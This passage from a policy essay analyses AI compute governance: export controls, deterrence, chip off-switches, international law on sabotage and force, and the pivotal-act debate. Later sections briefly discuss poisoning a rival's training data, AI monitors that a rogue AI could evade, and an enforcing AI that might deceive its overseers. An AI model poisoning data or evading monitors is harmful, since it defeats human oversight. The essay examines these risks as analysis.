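A rule that binds only one government may be right if the danger is that this government will use AI to attack its neighbours, just as a court can take away one person's gun and let another person keep theirs. Amodei's case for export controls rests mainly on this kind of danger. But if the danger is that developers will lose control of AI, the harm to victims is the same whichever country the developers are in. A government that denies chips to others on that ground, while its own companies train the largest models, has no good answer to the charge of hypocrisy.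 Officials often use both arguments for the same ban, but only the argument about attack can justify exempting their own country.

MAIM is harder to classify because each side can hurt the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this makes the restraint mutual, since deterrence slows down both countries when a race would speed them up. Barnett and Scher describe how progress could stall without cooperation, because each government would hold back to avoid provoking the others.

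MAIM would restrain both sides without giving them a common rule. The United States might regard a cluster of 100,000 chips as ordinary commerce at home and as a provocation in China. Under a treaty, China could show that it was below an agreed limit, but under MAIM it could only guess what would anger Washington, and might guess wrong. Mutual threats also protect only countries that can make them. Brazil, for example, could be sabotaged but could do little in return.

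The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Barnett and Scher mention, made mutual vulnerability an agreed rule. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. Rivals that followed MAIM's advice against fortifying data centres would accept a similar exposure without a written agreement, inspections or any procedure for leaving. The 1972 treaty had such a procedure, and the United States used it to withdraw in 2002.

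A measure can also be reciprocal and still be unacceptable, as when two countries bomb each other's data centres. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, considered limiting a wronged state to responding in kind. It rejected the idea, partly because such a rule would benefit states that commit outrages a decent government could not copy.

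### What a restored licence does not restore

Under Petrie's design for offline licences, a regulator could email a new licence and the owner could have the chips running again the same day. The hardware would work as well as before, but the owner would now know that someone else can stop its machines, and it would have lost time and possibly its lead over competitors.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s that stands idle for a month forgoes about 10²⁶ operations, enough for a training run at the American threshold. At 2025 prices the chips cost about $3 billion, so an owner who writes them off over five years loses roughly $50 million of their value in that month. A government that idled the cluster by mistake could reimburse the owner, but it could not compensate patients whose hospital lost its software when they needed it.

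A developer's lead is harder to restore than its computing power. Suppose an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese one and both advance at the same speed. If a regulator stops only the American developer for three months, the lead is gone, even if every chip restarts within a minute. If both stop, the American developer is still about three months ahead when they resume, though it might lose some ground because engineers can study published research while the chips are off. Whether a pause is reversible therefore depends partly on whether it is reciprocal, and this is the best argument for a switch like Buterin's that cannot single anyone out.

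An export ban is meant to make its target lose ground, so it would achieve nothing if the target got all of that ground back. Defenders of a ban can fairly say that officials can grant the next licence, but the ban works only to the extent that officials cannot undo the loss it has already caused.

Buyers' trust that a relaxed policy will last may be the slowest to recover. The US government's decisions to license the H20 again and to relax its policy on the H200 did little at first to bring Chinese buyers back. Programmers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have little reason to rewrite it for American ones, especially if the US government might change its policy again.

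An off-switch could have the same effect without anyone using it, and its mildness may even make matters worse. In the earlier model of deterrence, a state with 100 to lose from a catastrophe and 20 to lose by attacking held back below a 20% chance of catastrophe. Now suppose it can switch off the rival's chips for a month at a cost to itself of only 1. The threshold falls to:

1 ÷ 100 = 1%

On these numbers, the state in that example would switch off the rival's chips on its initial 5% suspicion, before its intelligence service had issued any warning, and would have little reason to switch them on again. A reversible measure does less harm each time, but its holder will be tempted to use it much more often and on much weaker evidence.

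A company that thinks its data centres are unlikely to be bombed but quite likely to be shut down may pay a lot for chips without an off switch, and a government may fund an entire chip industry for the same reason. The industry's factories would remain after the original dispute ended.

### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

International lawyers classify hostile acts by the duty the acting state has broken and what could excuse the breach. The International Law Commission adopted the main rules on excuses in 2001. These rules are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

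Retorsion breaks no duty, so it needs no excuse. The Commission's examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of aid. A state's refusal to sell chips also counts as retorsion, as long as that state has not promised to trade freely. The United States and China have both made such promises as members of the World Trade Organization, so their dispute there depends on the exception for national security. If the exception did not apply, the United States could not justify its ban simply by calling it a response to Chinese misconduct in trade, because members need the organisation's permission before they suspend trade obligations in retaliation for another member's breach.

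A countermeasure does break a duty, and the law excuses it because another state broke one first. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit training runs and to supply each other with chip licences, and China exceeded the limit. Under Articles 49 to 53, the United States would have to:

1. Call on China to stop the breach and repair any harm.
2. Give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless it had to act urgently to protect its rights.
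3. Withhold something it owed China, such as the licences, in proportion to the injury.
4. Choose, as far as possible, a measure that it could later undo.
5. Restore the licences as soon as China complied.

The International Law Commission accepts that a countermeasure may do some lasting damage as a side effect, so the duty to choose a reversible one is not absolute. But irreparable harm to the target could amount to punishment, which is not a lawful purpose for a countermeasure, and Article 50 prohibits any use of force. An expiring licence fits these limits well, but wiping a developer's only copy of a model would fit them badly.

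The state acts at its own risk. If the suspicious run turned out to be a weather simulation, the United States would be the lawbreaker. Warnings in the earlier example were wrong about two times in three, so this risk would be a real deterrent to a government that cared about the legal result.

The Commission considers a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate if it suspends the duty that was breached or a closely related one, though it does not require this. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had broken the agreement by abandoning its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate despite Hungary's breach. If a country breached a limit on AI training, suspending chip licences would therefore be easier to defend than cutting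 the country off from all cloud computing.

### The missing breach

At present a countermeasure against an AI project would usually have no legal basis, because no rule of international law forbids a state to train a large model. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law has left the development of disruptive military technology largely to defence contractors and military planners. In addition, a private company's training run does not count as an act of its government unless the government directs or controls it.

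*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a possible way round this. It argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction, and that no legitimate aim could justify such a risk. An omission can be a wrongful act, so on this view a government that let a reckless project continue would already be breaking the law.

The argument would need much wider acceptance before anyone could safely rely on it. The duty would be owed to all states, and the Commission left open what states may do about a breach that injures no state in particular. The duty would also bind any state that accused another of breaching it. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute but no binding federal safety standards, would have trouble accusing China of failing to regulate.

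### Where lawyers disagree about cyber operations

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions on when one state may enter another's computers. France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access is unlawful. Most Western governments consider it unlawful only if it has some effect, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty applies online, and the United States has avoided a clear answer.

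The choice matters for AI because a foreign agency can copy a model's weights without disrupting the model. France would call this intrusion unlawful, but most other Western governments would have difficulty doing so. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to give the finished model a hidden flaw, is even harder to classify. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned part of the data behind major models for as little as $60. The flaw might appear months later or never, so a test based on effects gives little protection at the time of the attack.

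The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. Corn and Jensen think China's AI research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases the research is not unlawful interference in American affairs either, which rules out countermeasures. But they conclude that some carefully designed operations would break no rule and so would need no such justification.

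The legal conclusion depends on an operation's purpose as well as its method. International law forbids a state to coerce another in matters that are the other state's to decide. An operation that only made some Chinese models worse might not be coercive, whereas one intended to force China to abandon its AI policy might be. MAIM is meant to make a rival give up a project, which is close to prohibited coercion. An operation that caused enough physical damage could also count as a use of force. Many lawyers classify Stuxnet that way, though no government has.

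Kurosaki expects the law to move towards the French position. More than fifty countries had begun nearly 130 national AI projects by January 2026, and their governments will want legal protection for them. The forecast may be too confident, even with so many states on that side, because the governments that carry out the most intrusions have not stopped. Russia and China usually deny their intrusions, which at least leaves the rule intact.

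The American position fails the test of reciprocity, to the United States' own disadvantage. Because the position leaves American agencies free to enter foreign networks, the United States has no clear legal ground for complaint when someone steals or poisons an American model. It could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats, since these acts of retorsion do not require a prior legal wrong. But it could not easily take countermeasures, which do require one, or ask its allies to declare jointly that the intrusion was illegal.

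The same uncertainty affects off-switches, whose legal status may depend on how they are engineered. The chips stop whether Washington lets a licence expire or sends a command to disable them inside a Chinese data centre. Letting the licence expire looks like retorsion, because Washington has only declined to provide something. Sending the command causes a loss of function on another state's territory, which most Western governments would treat as a violation if somebody did it to them.

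### Necessity and its limits

A state can sometimes plead necessity to justify breaking a duty, even though nobody has wronged it. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot use the plea.

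Necessity suits the fear of runaway AI better than countermeasures do, because it does not require another state to have done wrong, but its conditions are strict. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity, arguing that the dams threatened its environment and water supply. The Court accepted that a danger far in the future can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. It also held that the state making the plea cannot be the only judge of whether the conditions are met.

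Believing that the chance of extinction is 10% is an excellent reason to worry, but it only weakly supports a plea of necessity. Even a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would have to show that no other measure could prevent this, including negotiation and more expensive options. The other state would reply that its AI industry was also an essential interest.

The rule against pleading a danger the state helped cause may be the hardest to satisfy. American and Chinese developers are racing each other, so each government has contributed to the danger it would plead. A country with no large AI projects would have a stronger case, but could rarely do much to a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Even if its plea succeeds, a government may still owe compensation, which it would be wise to include in the expected cost of sabotage.

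### Force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use of force would itself be unlawful. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals make clear in advance how they would escalate. Some of the steps involve missiles, and a clear public warning of those could itself break the Charter.

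Lawyers disagree about when Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence. Middle East Eye summarises three readings set out by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic:

- A state may act only after an attack has occurred.
- A state may also act against an attack that is imminent.
- A state may act to prevent a future threat, particularly one to its existence.

Milanovic reports that most international lawyers reject the last reading. It is the only one that would cover an unfinished AI model. The second reading would require evidence that the rival was about to attack, and a government that had only just begun a training run would seldom be about to do so.

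Lawyers applied these readings to the strikes against Iran in June 2025. Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the strikes were not lawful self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) agrees, and adds that the loss of inspectors' access makes any claim of necessity harder to defend in retrospect. Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israel on the grounds that an Iranian attack was imminent. A defender of strikes on data centres would need evidence of a coming attack to make the same argument.

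Governments were also divided. Just Security lists the United States, France and Germany among those that reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. A scholars' statement on Völkerrechtsblog quotes the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation calling the attack a flagrant violation of the Charter. This division makes it hard to argue that states have quietly accepted preventive force.

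Self-defence is hardest to claim when the danger is an accident. If a Chinese company were about to lose control of an AI, China would not be attacking anybody, and might be as much at risk as its neighbours. Necessity fits such a case better, but under Article 26 it cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. Necessity therefore would not excuse the use of force against the danger that MIRI fears most. The Security Council could authorise action, if no permanent member vetoed it.

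Once a war has begun, the laws of war limit what each side may attack. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, explain that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Many centres serve both armies and hospitals from the same building. A bomb cannot destroy only the military servers, so an attacker must count the harm to everyone who depends on the other servers.

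Moffet and Travers consider Iran's attacks on Amazon's centres likely war crimes, and conclude that attacks on data centres are generally unlawful. That conclusion is right for a shared commercial cloud but too broad overall, since their own test would allow an attack on a centre that served only an army at war. They want states to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. This would protect patients in a war but would also help a rival find the military buildings. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends more generally that governments agree on when AI infrastructure is a lawful target.

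None of this guarantees restraint, since states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, as Rendall and colleagues point out. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States no longer even pretends that its uses of force are legal. If so, the law will not stop an American president who has decided to strike, though it may still affect whether allies lend their bases and whether other countries join in retaliation.

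### No single breaking point

Reciprocity, consent and reversibility fail at different measures. Reciprocity fails first, at identity and location checks that only foreigners face. Consent fails at export controls, which foreign buyers and governments have not agreed to. Reversibility also starts to fail there, because lifting the controls does not restore a lost lead, though the hardware itself stays intact under every measure short of destructive sabotage. A limit at any fixed point on the scale of force, such as remote disablement, would therefore permit some measures that are worse than others it forbade.

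Some of these failures are easy to fix. Congress could require the same location checks in Virginia as in Johor. American owners would complain, but the software costs little, and Malaysia could no longer object that the United States was imposing a duty it would not accept itself. An off-switch could require signatures from several countries, though each extra signature would bring more accidental shutdowns. Export controls can't be fixed in a similar way, because their value lies in depriving the target country of a lead. Their defenders have to show that the danger comes mainly from that country.

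Sabotage and strikes lack consent, and better engineering cannot supply it. An agreement could supply it for the states that signed. It would also create obligations, and a state that broke them would have committed the breach that countermeasures require. People who want tough enforcement therefore have a particular reason to want a treaty first. A state that switches off a rival's chips without one may be committing the first wrong, whereas a treaty would let it respond lawfully to cheating with a measure it could reverse the same day.

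Such a treaty could specify the response in advance, for example a month's pause for a suspect cluster, with compensation if inspectors found it harmless. Paying only for the idle chips would cost about $50 million for 100,000 H100s, which would hardly deter a government from making an accusation. Compensation would also have to cover some of the owner's lost lead, or the accuser could use false alarms to slow a competitor.

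## Is there a line between hardening and shaping the world?

No single level of force separates fair measures from unfair ones, so some people look for a different distinction. They would let a country harden itself as much as it likes, by repairing its software or stockpiling vaccines, but would forbid world-shaping measures, which decide for others, without their agreement, what they may build. Much of the debate about this distinction began with an idea far more drastic than any chip rule now in force.

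### One act by one project

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that somebody will have to carry out a pivotal act. He expects five other developers to have an AI able to destroy the world within two years of the first developer getting one. A careful developer achieves little by building only a weak, safe AI, because a careless developer will build a stronger one. The careful developer therefore has to use its own AI to stop the others while it has few or no rivals.

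Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using swarms of microscopic machines to burn every GPU (the most common kind of AI chip) in the world. He chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable, and he can honestly say he does not advocate this one. He calls it a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. He also argues that nobody will find a "pivotal weak act", since an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

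The *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so they do a century of work in under four days. This would take nothing away from other developers. A pivotal act is therefore not always a world-shaping measure, although burning the world's chips would be both.

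*We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after the release of GPT-5, objects that the idea of a pivotal act concentrates on hardware and neglects people and power. Burning existing GPUs only causes a delay unless something stops people from building new ones. Whoever carried out the act would then have to maintain permanent supervision, much like that in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, but without countries' agreement.

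### Many hands instead of one

*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argues against planning such an act. Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. But he denies that the first developer must therefore stop the others by force, in which he includes hacking, wrecking hardware, threats and AI-written media campaigns. He says a developer could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help to regulate everyone. Critch originally called such efforts "legitimate", but changed this to "a broader base of consensual actors" after a reader complained that the word blurred several claims together.

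He expects much of the damage to come from the plan before anyone carries it out. Rivals would hear of it from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race to build a powerful AI first. The developer would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Once the developer had a powerful AI, these people would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

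Critch wants humanity to have devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and he would allow their use in an emergency, such as against a country that was developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build the devices.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines a far more secure internet combined with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. An institution that imposed this on everybody would be performing a pivotal act. If many states and companies each built a part of it, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He considers this safer because the world would change piece by piece and people would have less reason to fear a sudden takeover.

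Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer, and what violence the organisers would inflict on countries that refused. He added that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He was right to ask, because although sharing out the work gives more people a chance to object, a country that does not want the emitters faces the same choice whether one company or forty governments insist on installing them.

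Critch's alternative also depends on governments taking an interest. A reader of his first post replied that people consider acting alone because they do not expect to persuade the United Nations, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Governments have become more interested since 2022 but are still far from agreeing on limits.

### Defence, and a world that may need policing

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and should prefer those that do not rely on a central authority. Air filters, fast vaccines and secure phones all qualify. He thinks such tools protect freedom as well as safety. If software is hard to hack, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Similarly, Switzerland's mountains make it hard to invade,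 so it can leave a lot of power with its provinces.

Buterin wants defences that keep people safe whoever is in charge. In *d/acc* (2025), he criticised export controls because they rely on trusting only one's own side. If someone has to limit computing power, he would rather the limits apply equally to everyone.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers whether defence of this kind might not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. No government could remove the ingredients, and Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to use such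 a weapon whatever the punishment.

Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology will make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing it, and the world becomes far better at stopping states. Protection could then require monitoring everywhere, since a single unmonitored country might be enough to cause the disaster. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He compares a state that refused to take part, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

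Bostrom leaves open whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, and whether protection would be worth the danger of tyranny. Buterin cites Bostrom's "freedom tag", a surveillance device that everyone would wear, as an example of what to avoid, because the people at the centre are often the source of the risk. But he expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, so his international off-switch would only buy time for better defences. If those defences never came, he would face the same choice as Bostrom, between leaving the world unprotected and risking tyranny.

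### Where the line might go

A sharp line would ease some of the fears that Critch describes. If an AI developer promised never to touch anyone else's chips, a rival whose chips stopped working would know that somebody had broken a rule. A promise to act proportionately would leave more room for argument. A line also restrains people who believe they are saving the world and might otherwise justify almost anything to themselves. Yudkowsky's argument gives the line some support too. If no weak act can stop every dangerous project, anyone determined to stop them all must eventually override people who refuse, and hardening cannot do that.

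Property is the simplest place to draw the line, and Critch's definition of force depends heavily on it. A country could do what it liked with its own systems but could not touch anybody else's. This rule would allow too much, because a worldwide refusal to sell chips touches nobody's property and could still hold a country back for years. It would also forbid some ordinary defence, such as police seizing a server that criminals are using to attack hospitals.

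Another possible test is whether a measure leaves other people's options open. Refusing to sell chips fails this test, but defence also removes options. A vaccine, for example, takes away an enemy's option of blackmailing a country with the disease. The test works only if it ignores options that would harm others.

A line based on agreement has to specify whose agreement matters. Agreement matters when somebody stands to lose something from a measure. Stockpiling vaccines, for example, is harmless, and a country can do it without anyone's permission.

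For the same reason, the number of actors is a poor guide to whether a measure is hardening or shaping the world. A country that vaccinates its population is hardening itself even if it acts alone, and an attack by fifty countries is still an attack, although more participants may catch more mistakes.

The most workable line considers both people's options and their agreement. On this view, a measure shapes the world if it prevents others, without their agreement, from doing something they could otherwise do without harming anyone. The table shows how each simple test treats two easy cases and four harder ones.

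| Measure | Touches others' property? | Takes away others' options? | Can go ahead without their agreement? | Can one actor do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine stockpile | No | Only the option to harm | Yes | Yes |
| Chip register | No | Few, if it only keeps records | Yes at home; abroad, other states must join | Yes, on its own soil |
| One-sided remote access ban | It limits how foreign owners use their chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
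| Hardware that needs international signatures | Yes, when it stops | Yes, for nearly everyone at once | Not without the main chipmaking countries | Not to build it, but any one signer can stop the chips |
| Treaty enforced on a non-signatory | Yes, if members use force | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the draft |
| Burning all GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Yudkowsky's scenario |

A chip register is hardening, or close to it, as long as officials only keep records. Owners lose some privacy but can still build whatever they could before.

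The American remote access rule of November 2026 is on the shaping side of the line. A Chinese company that wants to rent a thousand H100s in Johor loses that option without having agreed to. The rule also limits which customers data centres may serve with chips they already own. If it covered only new sales, supporters could fairly say that the United States was only declining to supply chips, which nobody has a right to.

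Buterin's hardware is harder to classify as either hardening or shaping the world. It would take computing power from almost everyone, but under a rule that governments had agreed on, and nobody could grant exemptions to those they favoured. He would leave a small share of the world's compute running, partly so that nobody needs to force small countries to take part. Countries that import all their chips might still have no say in the design. Each of the three signers would also have a veto, so any one of them could impose a pause on the whole world.

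The treaty falls on both sides of the line because its members agree to a limit that it also imposes, by threat, on countries that never signed. Bostrom would answer that some refusals endanger everyone. A country that trains a model with a real chance of killing people abroad is also making a decision for others without their agreement.

### Why the line may not hold

That answer shows where the combined test is weakest. The test protects only harmless options, and people disagree about whether training a very large model is harmless. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will see an attack on the data centre as defence, while someone who puts it near zero will see an unprovoked attack on a business. They could agree on where the line is and still disagree about which side of it the strike falls on.

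Protection can also threaten others unintentionally. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how a state that makes itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off. He thought the danger depended on whether defence was easier than attack and whether other states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When defence is easier and recognisable, states can protect themselves without alarming others. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and defensive and offensive preparations look the same.

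Missile shields, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited, are the classic example of a defence that alarms a rival. Some AI defences can cause the same alarm. A country that had repaired every flaw in its own software could attack other networks with less fear of retaliation. Stockpiling vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet caught is a sensible precaution, but a country planning to release the disease would also want the stockpile first.

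Openness can make defence easier to recognise. If a country publishes its software repairs and vaccine recipes, its rivals become safer too. Buterin reports that Balvi, a group that funds work against airborne diseases, insists on open source for all its projects. But publishing a repair reveals the flaw, which attackers can exploit on systems where the repair hasn't been installed. Openness also doesn't help much with chips, because a cluster used to find and repair flaws can be used to find and exploit them, and the building looks the same from outside in both cases.

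Another objection is that monitoring and disabling use the same machinery. This is much truer of a licence than of a register. A chip that needs a new licence every week already contains everything required to stop it. A register would help officials find chips and seize or bomb them, but they could not use it to switch the chips off.

Small steps can also add up without any one of them being decisive. Arbital compares the future of AI to a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a bad one. A step that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, while one that raises it from 10% to 90% is. Eighty steps that each added one percentage point would have the same total effect. Control over chips could grow in the same way, and Bostrom describes how surveillance might spread gradually through convenience until it needed only "one more turn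 of the screw".

American policy gives this worry some support. The controls first covered exports of fast chips, then Chinese-owned companies abroad, and then what foreign data centres do with their machines. Foster's operating licences would be a further step. Because each rule closed a gap in an earlier one, officials seldom had to defend all the controls at once. But Washington has also repealed the Diffusion Rule and relaxed its policy on the H200, so one step does not always lead to another.

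### When AI does the watching

Advanced AI would make monitoring cheaper, but it could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a concern Forethought raised about coups. Buterin credits humans in the loop with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall. Disabling every large cluster in the world would now take the cooperation of thousands of people in several countries. If AI systems could do the work, a few officials might manage it without the broad agreement it now needs in practice.

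AI enforcement would also leave less time to notice mistakes. Suppose AI monitors check 10,000 clusters every hour and wrongly shut one down in one of every ten million checks. They would make about 88 million checks a year and cause about nine wrongful shutdowns. Human reviewers could catch many of these, but only if the system waited for their review, and people who fear a fast-moving AI would not want it to wait.

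The monitors might also be easy to fool. In the discussion of Critch's immune system, one reader suspected that any program able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so it could be hacked. A rogue AI could then evade the alarm or interfere with the decision to act on it. Another reader asked whether a system based in the United States would fire on a machine in China or Russia.

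Critch worries that the enforcing AI could itself be deceptive. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI able to destroy the world's GPUs would be operating at a dangerous level, and that its makers could not learn by failing a thousand times first. An AI that only checked declared training runs could be much less powerful. It could also protect privacy by reading a company's files and telling inspectors only whether the company had kept to the limit. Using AI therefore makes it more important to separate monitoring from enforcement.

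### A vague line is still a line

None of these objections shows that hardening and shaping the world are the same thing. A distinction can be useful even if some cases are hard to classify. Repairing a hospital's software is hardening and burning every GPU on Earth is not, even if people disagree about registers and shared off-switches. Buterin makes a similar point about defence, which he compares to freedom and equality, ideas that people use despite disagreeing about their boundaries.

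A vague line causes trouble when rivals have to rely on it. Each will tend to place its own measures on the acceptable side, and neither can prove the other wrong. Lawmakers deal with this by choosing an exact rule somewhere in the unclear area. People mature gradually, for example, but many countries let them vote from the age of 18. For chips, governments could forbid any mechanism that lets an outsider stop a machine unless the buyer and the host state have agreed to it. This would not settle every case or cover sales bans, but an engineer could check whether a particular chip complied.

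### Keeping a register from becoming a switch

Bostrom uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that its owners could easily use for oppression. To lower the risk, he suggests that several independent parties must approve before the system operates, and that officials should see only the information they need. For a chip register, this could mean that no single agency could open a company's file on its own.

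Splitting control among several people protects against misuse only to the extent that they decide independently. Suppose that each of three keyholders has a 10% chance of approving an improper request. All three will approve it 0.1% of the time if they decide independently, but 10% of the time if two of them always follow the third. Three agencies that answer to one president would offer little protection, and three close allies might not offer much more.

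An expiry date forces legislators to justify a system again, though they often renew it. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, the US Congress renewed the law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. But the part of the Patriot Act that officials had used to collect telephone records in bulk lapsed in 2020. For chips, an expiry date meant to protect owners has to apply to the government's authority, so that the machines keep running when it lapses. If the owner's licence expired instead, they would stop.

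Outside review suits monitoring better than disabling. A court can take a month to decide whether an agency may read a register, and nobody loses computing power in the meantime. If officials want to stop a training run they think could end in catastrophe tomorrow, a court will probably hear the case only after they have acted.

A more dependable safeguard is to leave the stopping mechanism out of the chip. A government that controlled only a register would have to design the mechanism, persuade manufacturers to install it, and either update existing chips or wait for owners to replace them. Owners and other governments would see this and could object.

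Bostrom considers that delay a serious problem. He thinks a danger could appear within days, leaving too little time to build a response, and he suggests that states might develop intrusive powers in advance without coming close to using them fully. Buterin also wants his switch ready before the emergency. Petrie estimates that a government that began only when the danger was obvious could need up to a year to produce even a first version of offline licensing.
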